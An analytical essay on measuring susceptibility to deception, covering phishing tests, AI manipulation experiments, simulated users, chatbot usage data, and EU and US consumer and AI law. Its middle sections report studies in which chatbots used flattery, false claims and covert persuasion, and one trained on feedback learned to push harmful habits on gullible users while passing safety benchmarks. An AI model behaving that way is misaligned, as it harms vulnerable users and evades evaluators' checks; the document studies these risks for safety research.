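If questionnaire scores have a correlation of 0.25 with how easily people are fooled, the subgroup chosen by questionnaire has a fooling rate 8 points above the mean, while the people who are actually easiest to fool average 32 points above it. The lab would find a quarter of the excess risk and miss four-fifths of the most easily fooled people. A small difference between a questionnaire-based subgroup and everyone else is therefore weak evidence that people are about equally easy to fool.

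### Testing the same employees again and again

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and record who clicks. Unlike a questionnaire, this measures behaviour, and it can be repeated many times on the same people. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long study in which more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations received over 13,000 of these emails, about ten each.

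Luck alone can produce the "repeat clickers" that security staff often worry about, a small group who keep failing these tests and account for a large share of the clicks. If 1,300 equally careful employees each received ten emails and had a 10% chance of clicking on each, about 90 of them (7%) would click at least three times, and they would account for 23% of all clicks. To show that some people are especially easy to fool, an employer needs to find more repeat clickers than luck would produce, or find that the same people keep clicking in a new round of emails.

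Training makes the records harder to interpret. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) point out that employers usually train only the people who click, who are already more susceptible than average. In a hypothetical company, a tenth of the staff click on 40% of phishing emails and the rest click on 5%. Nearly half of those who click on the first email belong to the easily fooled tenth. Without training, the clickers would click on 21% of later emails and everyone else on 7%. If training prevents a third of the clickers' later clicks, their rate falls to 14%, which is still twice the rate of their untrained colleagues. Comparing the two groups would make the training look like a failure, while comparing the clickers' 100% rate on the first email with their 14% rate afterwards would make it look far more effective than it was.

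Hydari and colleagues also stress how hard it is to separate habit from stable differences between people. An employee who clicks in March and again in June may be easy to fool, or clicking in March may have helped to form a habit. An employer could help to separate these explanations by sending a random half of the staff an unusually convincing test email, training nobody for a while, and then sending everyone the same ordinary test emails. The half who received the convincing email should click more later on if clicking creates a habit, but the two halves should click equally often if differences between people are stable and clicking has no lasting effect.

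### Traits and deception by AI

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether psychological measures predict how people respond to misleading AI. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) measured 99 Polish students' awareness that they might be wrong by asking how far they agreed with statements such as that their views on health could be as mistaken as anyone else's. Each student then read one of three conversations, written by GPT-4, in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one made dubious claims such as that exercise detoxifies the brain, and one claimed that muscles produce electromagnetic fields that realign nerve pathways.

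Humbler students found both the dubious conversation (a correlation of −0.39) and the wildest one (−0.46) less credible. Humility was unrelated to how credible students found the accurate conversation (−0.04). This suggests humble people are better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of everything. Humility didn't predict whether students realised an AI was involved, and students who realised it found the advice just as credible as those who didn't.

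With only 33 students per conversation, these correlations are imprecise. The difference between the accurate conversation and the wildest one could be due to chance (p = 0.07), although an analysis that combined the two misleading conversations found a clearer difference (p = 0.002). Each level of accuracy also had only one conversation, so the study has the same weakness as a lie-detection experiment with one sender. Something else about the wording might explain the result, which Rządeczka and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive.

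#### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, measured both whether people noticed manipulation and whether they went along with it. In the study, 150 Americans used an AI to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the researchers had the AI use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery, a false claim to personal memories or a description of two hotels that favoured the more expensive, lower-rated one. People could flag any message that seemed manipulative, and after each tactic they decided whether to follow the AI's suggestion. A fifth of the participants had no help, and the rest received either a briefing beforehand or warnings during the conversation.

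Most people (80%) flagged nothing. Those who scored better on the MIST, which everyone took afterwards, flagged slightly more of the manipulative messages (a correlation of 0.19), but they followed the AI's suggestions about as often as everyone else (−0.07, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to 0.09). The warnings also affected flagging and following differently. People who saw a warning they could dismiss followed 54% of the suggestions, compared with 72% for people without help, but flagged hardly any more messages.

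Part of the gap may come from the measures. Some people may have noticed a tactic but not flagged it. Following a suggestion also isn't always a mistake. One of the AI's "harmful" suggestions was to enjoy high-calorie food on holiday, which plenty of people would do anyway.

People's decisions were nevertheless fairly consistent. Within the five groups, the share of suggestions that people followed had a standard deviation of 17 to 23 percentage points. Luck alone would produce about 15 points over ten decisions, and removing it leaves a true standard deviation of about 13 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 17. So some people were easier to steer than others, at least during that session, but the MIST headline test barely helped identify them. The tenth of people with the worst MIST scores would be expected to follow only about 2 percentage points more of the suggestions than average,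 compared with about 23 points for the tenth who were truly easiest to steer.

Trust in AI was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.22. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust after the conversations, so following the AI's advice may have increased it. Participants also made choices at points where the AI used no tactic, so researchers could check whether the people who followed manipulative suggestions were simply agreeable.

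### One trait or several?

If one general trait made people easy to fool, those who did badly on one kind of test would tend to do badly on the others. Performance does seem to be correlated across similar tasks, such as judging headlines, but much less so across different kinds of task. In *The Gullible Person*, Teunisse (2020) found that people who scored high on the Gullibility Scale said they were more likely to answer scam emails. But their scores were unrelated to their general trust in others, their reasoning ability or how well they recognised profound-sounding nonsense. Nor did the scores predict decisions in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which players do worse if they cooperate with an untrustworthy partner.

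Measurement noise weakens observed correlations, but it can't by itself explain results this close to zero. If two tests measured exactly the same trait with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.50, their scores would still correlate at about 0.6.

The evidence therefore fits several narrower tendencies better than one strong general trait. These may include readiness to believe people and skill at judging news. A weak general trait could also exist. Researchers could test for one by giving a few hundred people a Turing test, a set of headlines, several persuasive conversations and some simulated phishing emails, then repeating everything some months later. Each task would need enough trials to measure individuals.

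For now, a lab that wants a vulnerable subgroup for a particular test would probably identify one better with a preliminary round of the same task than with a general questionnaire, as long as it then gives fresh trials to the people who did worst. Neither method would find people who are too ill or isolated to take part in studies.

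## Simulated users and records of real use

Experiments rarely include people who are severely ill, isolated or in crisis, partly because researchers rightly exclude anyone a manipulative chatbot might harm. To learn about these people, researchers can instead have language models play vulnerable users, which puts nobody at risk, or study what happens when large numbers of people use chatbots in daily life.

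### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please simulated users. Their main chatbot was Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. In one setting it acted as a therapist for people with problems such as drinking, gambling or anger. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

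Some of the users were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave well with everyone else. In one test, two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff differed only in their character traits. The chatbot suggested that the independent version explore the causes of his anger, and told the gullible version to yell more often.

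A mean would barely show this. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful replies 1% of the time before training, and training raises that rate to 90% for the 2% of users who are gameable and leaves it at 1% for the rest. The mean rises only to 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.8%.

| Summary of harmful replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 2.8% |
| Tail average, top tenth of users | 1% | 18.8% |
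| Tail average, top fiftieth of users | 1% | 90% |
| Gameable users as a named subgroup | 1% | 90% |

Even the top-tenth average understates the problem, because the chatbot treats four-fifths of the people in that tenth well. About 13% of random 100-person panels would include no gameable users.

Recruiting gameable people might not be enough either. The chatbot can treat them differently only if it recognises them, and a stranger who types for five minutes, with no profile or history, may reveal nothing that marks them as gameable. Automated tests also missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

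#### How clear must the signs be?

In further experiments, half the users were gameable and the signs of which ones were subtler. The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when the only clue was whether they liked red or blue. In the two hardest versions, users' first messages differed only slightly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely mainly on how they responded. In those versions, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

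Targeting should be harder when gameable users are rare, for the same reason that Herley's scammers struggle to find rare victims. If a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else, it raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of users are gameable, any evidence that a particular user is gameable is enough. When 2% are, the odds start at 49 to 1 against, so the evidence must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A profile that makes it nearly explicit that someone is gullible can meet that standard. Ordinary conversations may or may not, although a chatbot that remembers months of them has a lot of evidence to use.

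The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it happens in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people reward harmful replies, which seems likely. The amount of harm depends on the size of that minority, how consistently its members reward such replies, and what companies do to prevent it, none of which can be learned from simulated ratings.

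### Advice that is safe for most people

A chatbot can also harm vulnerable people while treating everyone alike. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less and exercise more is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

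The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and financial questions. Professionals in each field wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for each client. The table averages the results for the three chatbots.

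| Person receiving the advice | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". If 75% of users had low vulnerability, 20% medium and 5% high, the mean score for health advice would be 4.9, close to the generic score of 5.1. Rating answers for a generic user can therefore estimate the mean reasonably well but miss the users most at risk.

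In practice, users often reveal something about themselves. When the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. That was still about a point below the scores o3 gave the same answers when it was given no information about the client. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those people said they were most likely to share, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

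These scores measure something different from a fooling rate. The anorexia patient may be no easier to persuade than the runner, but following the same advice could harm her more. A test of persuasion alone would not show that she is vulnerable.

The scores are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. o3 might give low marks to almost any advice for a client with so many problems. The researchers could test this by asking professionals to write careful answers for the most vulnerable clients. If o3 rated those answers as safe, its low scores for the chatbots would be more convincing.

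### Do simulated people react like real ones?

Simulated users are most useful when researchers want to know what a chatbot does. Using them to predict how people will react is riskier.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a short game in which people learn how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to persuade them to donate to charity, book a particular hotel or hand over money for no specific reason. The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by about 42% across the three scenarios.

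The request for money came from MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one AI system tries to get money out of another. Fan and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 57% for GPT-4o in that test. In their own version, also with GPT-4o, only 32.4% of the people who had not played the game agreed to pay.

The human figure of 32.4% is imprecise. The comparison group had 133 people spread over three scenarios, and the figure fits either 11 people out of 34 or 12 out of 37. The 95% interval runs from about 20% to 49%, still below 57%. Participants also knew they would not lose real money, and those in the comparison group who agreed to pay offered an average of $61. Fewer would probably have paid with their own money at stake, so the AI-to-AI test may have overstated people's susceptibility by even more.

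But this is one scenario, and 57% was the top of OpenAI's range. Researchers can't derive a general correction from the gap, such as halving every simulated rate, because a different model playing the target might be harder to persuade than people are.

The spread between simulated users is even less informative than their average. In Squire's furniture scam, for example, the gap between credulous and guarded buyers came from the instructions Squire gave them. A tail average for a simulated panel therefore largely reflects the researcher's assumptions about how gullible the most gullible people are.

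Researchers could check a simulation against people who have faced the same task many times. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, for example, each participant decided ten times whether to follow a manipulative AI's suggestion. A good simulation should reproduce how often participants followed the suggestions on average and how much they differed, and ideally predict who followed the most. A simulation that passed could still fail for people with psychosis or dementia, for whom there would be no experimental results to check it against.

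A safer use is to change one detail of a simulated user's profile and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changes, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner. Giving worse advice to the gullible version is a fault whether or not a real person would have followed the advice.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

Records of real use avoid the problem of unrealistic users. They also show how often people come across persuasive messages, which laboratory experiments can't measure because they pay everyone to have the conversation.

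*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

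The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that these effects would have shifted a ballot vote on the question by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that people rarely encountered the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the treated group, and after five weeks the message had reached just a third of them. The researchers then added topic suggestions and an economic news story to the platform to create more openings, but 40% of the treated group still never encountered the message. Exposure was this low even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject that fits easily into talk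 about jobs and money.

Lack of exposure explains only some of the tenfold gap. Treatment raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If everyone else in the treated group was unaffected, the effect on those it reached was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and their effect may have faded before the final survey. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

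Someone estimating the risk of covert political persuasion should therefore multiply a laboratory effect by the share of people likely to have such a conversation, and probably reduce the result further for weaker messages. That share can be very small. According to Anthropic figures that the researchers cite, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

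The same reasoning doesn't apply to every kind of harm. In the experiment, the chatbot had to wait for an opportunity, but someone who believes that strangers are following them may raise the subject themselves, for hours every day. The people most at risk could therefore also have the most exposure.

#### What the average can't rule out

The average covert effect was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. That could mean a tiny shift in everyone, or a two-point shift in one person in 40 and none in the rest. Only about 1,150 of the treated participants completed the final survey, so in the second case about 29 people would have shifted.

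The sample may not have included anyone from much rarer groups. If one person in 10,000 were extremely susceptible, a sample of 1,422 would have only a 13% chance of including one. Even if the researchers had checked all 1,150 respondents for severe harm and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.26%, or about 2 million people in a service with 800 million users. Questions about basic income also would not reveal a delusion or a suicidal crisis.

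The researchers emailed almost five million voters, and only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The sample did include more older people than most online panels, with about a fifth aged 65 or over.

### Rare cases among millions of users

Company records cover enough people to include rare cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the approximately 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

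| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added. If the 1,422 treated participants in the eight-week experiment resembled ChatGPT users, about one of them (0.07%) would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania. A panel of 100 would probably include nobody from any of the three groups.

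A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The 560,000 people who show signs of psychosis each week could add up to anything from 560,000 a year, if they are always the same people, to 29 million, if they are different people every week. Finding the actual number would require following individual accounts over time.

Small detection errors also matter when cases are this rare. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis, and an automatic detector finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, most of them wrongly. Missed cases would instead lower the estimated rate. Human review can catch some errors, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny group at OpenAI that reads disturbing messages could not keep up with them.

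#### Conversations are not people

In a study published in January 2026, Anthropic researchers used an automated system to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of potential "disempowerment", meaning that the AI might distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 and for distorted actions in one in 6,000.

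These rates can't be converted directly into numbers of people. If a million people each have ten conversations in a week, a rate of one in 1,300 means that about 7,700 of those conversations have severe potential for distorted beliefs. They could involve 7,700 people with one such conversation each, or 770 people with ten each. The second group would be smaller but probably in much more danger. Like a Turing test with one trial per judge, a rate per conversation doesn't show whether the failures are spread across many people or concentrated in a few.

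The study measured the potential for harm because a transcript often doesn't show what someone believed or did afterwards. It found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded harmful replies in a similar way, so this finding is some evidence that their simulation is realistic. The finding doesn't show that a chatbot trained on real ratings would learn to target vulnerable people.

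#### How chatbots respond to distress

A count of distressed users doesn't show whether chatbots treat them well. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages and replies from conversations with GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond to signs of distress with advice, sympathy, a follow-up question or something else.

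GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, Replika mostly asked questions and Character.AI had no dominant style. The comparison is rough, because Replika and Character.AI users chose which conversations to donate, while 110 people talked with GPT-4.1 as part of a study.

Over the four weeks of the GPT-4.1 study, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question when people described emotional distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chatbot also became more likely to set limits on the conversation or refer people elsewhere. A test with one session per person would miss these changes.

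Chu and colleagues also compared groups of users, though they treat these results as exploratory. GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question when people with higher levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness talked about distressing events. Replika was 26 points more likely to ask one when high-risk users described inner distress. So any difference in how chatbots treat vulnerable users may depend on the chatbot.

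The audit can show that a chatbot responds differently to different people, but it doesn't measure whether those differences cause harm. Being asked fewer questions might leave someone feeling dismissed, but a referral to a doctor might be exactly what they need. Researchers would have to follow those people to find out whether the differences matter.

### Did the chatbot cause the distress?

The 560,000 people in OpenAI's figure showed possible signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, but many might have been ill without it. Any service with 800 million users will have many with serious mental illness. Distress can also lead people to chatbots, especially if they have nobody else to talk to. A chatbot could be making some of these people worse, helping others and having no effect on the rest, and the weekly rate isn't enough to tell how many are in each group.

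Reports of individual cases suggest how chatbots could contribute to delusions. *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (CBS News) describes delusions that can develop when chatbots affirm or encourage grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) covers an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced such beliefs. But all the users in the analysis were already delusional, so it can't show how common the problem is. To find out whether reinforcement made these users worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people whose chatbots disagreed.

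Hospital records have a related problem. At one large medical centre, 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*). Whether first-episode patients are at higher risk depends on what share of all the centre's psychosis patients they made up. If they made up 61%, their rate of AI-related cases would be the same as that of other patients, but if they made up 20%, it would be about six times as high.

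A higher rate would still have two possible explanations. Chatbots might help trigger a first episode, or newly ill people might be more likely to confide in a chatbot because they have no diagnosis or treatment yet. Comparing when symptoms began with when the chats took place could help separate these explanations, though early symptoms are often hard to date.

Companies could get much better evidence by releasing each new model to a random half of users first and comparing rates of distress between the two halves. Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% with 80% power would take about 2.3 million users in each half. No university laboratory could recruit that many, but that is well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. The comparison would show whether the new version was worse than the old one, but not whether people would be better off without either.

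It would also need a measure of distress from outside the conversations. Users may mention suicidal thoughts less often to a chatbot that stops asking follow-up questions, so the recorded rate could fall without anyone being safer. Links to health records would help. So would a short survey of a random sample of consenting users in both groups, although the people in most trouble may be the least likely to reply.

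## Whose reaction counts in law and in safety frameworks

Courts and regulators had to choose whose reaction counts long before AI developers did. A judge deciding whether an advert is misleading needs to know whom it has to mislead. Nearly every advert would be illegal if misleading one gullible customer were enough, and almost none would be if the customer had to be perfectly rational. AI developers now face the same choice when they write down which dangers they will test for.

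### Three reference people in EU consumer law

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) governs how businesses may treat consumers across the European Union. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it both falls short of the care and honesty people can expect from a trader and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Material distortion means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision enough that they buy something or make some other transaction they otherwise would not have made.

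Whose behaviour has to change depends on the circumstances:

- By default, it is that of the average consumer whom the practice reaches, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect".
- If the trader directs the practice at a particular group, such as children, it is that of the average member of the group.
- If the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, it is that of the average member of this group, provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect.

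The rules for groups match the vulnerable-subgroup summary. No rule matches the worst-judge or tail-average summary. A group's average can hide its most easily fooled members.

The directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not statistical and tells courts to work out that consumer's "typical reaction". Despite the word "average", this seems closer to what most people would do than to the mean. If one customer in 20 loses €1,000 to a practice and the rest lose nothing, the mean loss is €50, but the typical customer loses nothing.

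Persuasion experiments can't always reveal the typical reaction. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, the chatbot's promotion changed the choice of somewhere between 34% and 61% of shoppers, so the data can't show whether it won over most of them.

The rule for vulnerable groups is also hard to apply to credulity. Questionnaires identify easily fooled people so poorly that a trader could usually argue that such people are not a clearly identifiable group. That argument would fail for a trader who bought a list of past scam victims.

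### Can the average consumer be biased?

Psychologists have shown that most people make predictable mistakes, so a consumer who is "reasonably observant" might still be easy to mislead. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in 2024 in a case about an Italian bank, Compass Banca. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains that borrowers received an insurance contract to sign at the same time as the loan, covering risks unrelated to it. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as a single offer. It wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures and fined the bank €4.7 million. The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the concept of the average consumer should allow for people's limited rationality.

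The Court of Justice ruled that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that the risk of a bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair. A national court must still find it "duly established" that the practice would materially distort a reasonably observant person's behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold, as does *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling.

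The ruling lets judges assume that the average consumer is easier to mislead than a perfectly rational one, but it doesn't direct their attention to those who are easiest to mislead. The court distinguished the average consumer from a "very credulous or naïve" one. The ruling may therefore help borrowers if a bias leads most of them to misread an offer, but if only the most susceptible tenth are misled, they still have to rely on the rules for groups.

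The court also noted that people who apply for loans normally need money, that the contracts were complex, and that customers had little time to decide. A lab that wants to predict how the average consumer will react to such an offer should therefore not rely on volunteers reading it at leisure with nothing at stake.

*Who is the average consumer?* argues that courts can't define the average consumer only by measuring how real people behave, because they also have to decide how much protection people deserve. This seems right about setting the standard, but measurements can still show whether a practice meets it.

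### Reasonable consumers in the United States

In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) asks whether a claim or practice is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. Nobody has to prove that it actually misled anyone, though surveys and tests of adverts can serve as evidence.

A business isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, selling American-made pastry as "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reaction can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. A practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, though the FTC doesn't define that as a percentage.

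The FTC's rule is more protective than one based on the typical reaction, because a claim that misleads 30% of people may break the rule even though most people understand it. It also differs from the mean fooling rate, which counts everyone who is fooled, because it counts only the mistakes that someone has judged reasonable.

Fraudsters could argue that only a fool would have believed them. The FTC makes this argument difficult by presuming that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. The writer of an absurd email about a Nigerian fortune therefore can't easily defend it by pointing out that hardly anybody falls for it.

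When a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would react. It says terminally ill people might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure, so it would judge an advert aimed at them by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. The same rule can also make the standard less protective, because the FTC would judge a drug advert aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know.

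### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, or are intended to, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, under the same conditions on distortion and harm. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

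The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments left these two bans unchanged. The amendments added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

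#### Whose behaviour has to be distorted?

Article 5(1)(a) mentions both persons and groups, so it could protect a single unusually gullible user. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, mostly follow consumer law instead. The Commission tells authorities to ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual within the targeted group. Authorities may consider specific individuals where the average is hard to assess or doesn't work well, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its web page *Prohibited practices*.

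One of the Commission's examples seems to set a lower bar. In it, a wellbeing chatbot exploits people's vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. The company didn't intend this, but it could have expected "certain users" to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. The Commission says the ban would apply if the company took no suitable preventive measures, and it doesn't require the average user to follow the advice.

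The Commission also says a system can break the rule without anyone intending it to, for instance because it learned to manipulate people during training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues' experiment shows how that could happen. Their chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. The average user noticed nothing wrong, so an authority would need to consider the affected individuals or treat them as the targeted group.

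#### Who counts as vulnerable?

Article 5(1)(b) is narrower than consumer law in one respect, because its list does not include credulity. It protects a person who fails every test of susceptibility only if the system exploits a vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation, though Article 5(1)(a) could still protect them. The tail average therefore covers people whom Article 5(1)(b) does not, because it includes anyone who is easily fooled, whatever the cause.

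Vulnerability can also affect whether harm is significant. The Commission says a harm that would be minor for most people may be unacceptable for children or other vulnerable groups. A test that measures only how often people are misled can't show whether the resulting harm is significant. Researchers also can't ethically cause significant harm to find out how likely it is, so Akbulut and colleagues studied milder outcomes in their experiments for Google DeepMind.

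### What AI developers have agreed to measure

The Act's bans cover practices, such as selling or using a manipulative system. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of general-purpose AI models meet their other obligations under the Act. Signatories agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. In the Code, this means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

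Two different summaries follow from this description. For large populations, the mean effect is a natural starting point, although its consequences depend on how many people the system reaches. Important decision-makers are a small group and probably not vulnerable in the usual sense. A test would need to recruit people such as officials or executives, or at least people with similar expertise. Published persuasion experiments report many mean effects on the public but provide little evidence about decision-makers. The Code also doesn't require companies to publish their full assessments, so outsiders may not learn which summary a company used.

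#### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory level for manipulation. This level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

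The mean alone can't show whether a model has reached the level. "Systematically" suggests an effect on many people, which favours using the mean, but severe harm could come from a small effect on millions of people or a devastating effect on a few thousand.

Google DeepMind used the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. The results are averages over paid volunteers, so they support a conclusion about the mean but not about the tail average or the effect on a vulnerable group. King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to test ethically in situations where people might be more susceptible, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

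#### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the dangerous capabilities the company tracked. The highest level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, so whether a model reached it depended on the people who are hardest to persuade. A model that could persuade only the most gullible tenth of people to hand over their savings would have fallen far short of that level.

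In 2024, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o's persuasiveness with that of professional human writers. The comparison gave an average effect, which can't show whether a model could persuade almost anyone.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would handle the risk through other means, such as rules for how its models behave and restrictions on political campaigning. These measures can prevent harm, but they don't commit the company to measuring how persuasive a model is or to acting when a model passes some level of persuasiveness. OpenAI has still agreed to assess harmful manipulation, because it has signed the Code of Practice.

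### A sales pitch to people in debt

These rules are easiest to compare using a single case. Suppose a chatbot sells loans for paying off other debts. Everything it says is accurate, but its pitch leaves some people believing the loan will reduce the total they owe, when it will increase it. The pitch misleads 5% of all adults, but 40% of those in debt distress, meaning they can't keep up with their repayments. If one adult in 20 is in debt distress, the pitch misleads about 3% of everyone else.

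| Rule | Whose reaction counts | Share misled | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law, pitch aimed at all adults | Average consumer | 5% | Probably lawful |
| EU consumer law, pitch aimed at people in debt | Average member of the group | 40% | Uncertain |
| FTC, pitch aimed at all adults | Reasonable consumer | 5% | Uncertain |
| FTC, pitch aimed at people in debt | Reasonable member of the group | 40% | Probably deceptive |
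| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Person in a protected group | 40% | Illegal if the chatbot exploits their situation and significant harm is likely |

Under EU consumer law, a true statement can mislead through its presentation, so the chatbot's pitch could be misleading even if its statements are accurate. Since the pitch misleads only 40% of people in debt distress, the company could argue that the average person in that group understands the offer. A court could reply that the test isn't statistical and that a pitch which misleads two people in five is likely enough to mislead. The FTC's rule avoids this argument, since 40% is surely a significant minority, as long as their mistake was reasonable. It is less clear whether the 5% of the general public who are misled count as a significant minority.

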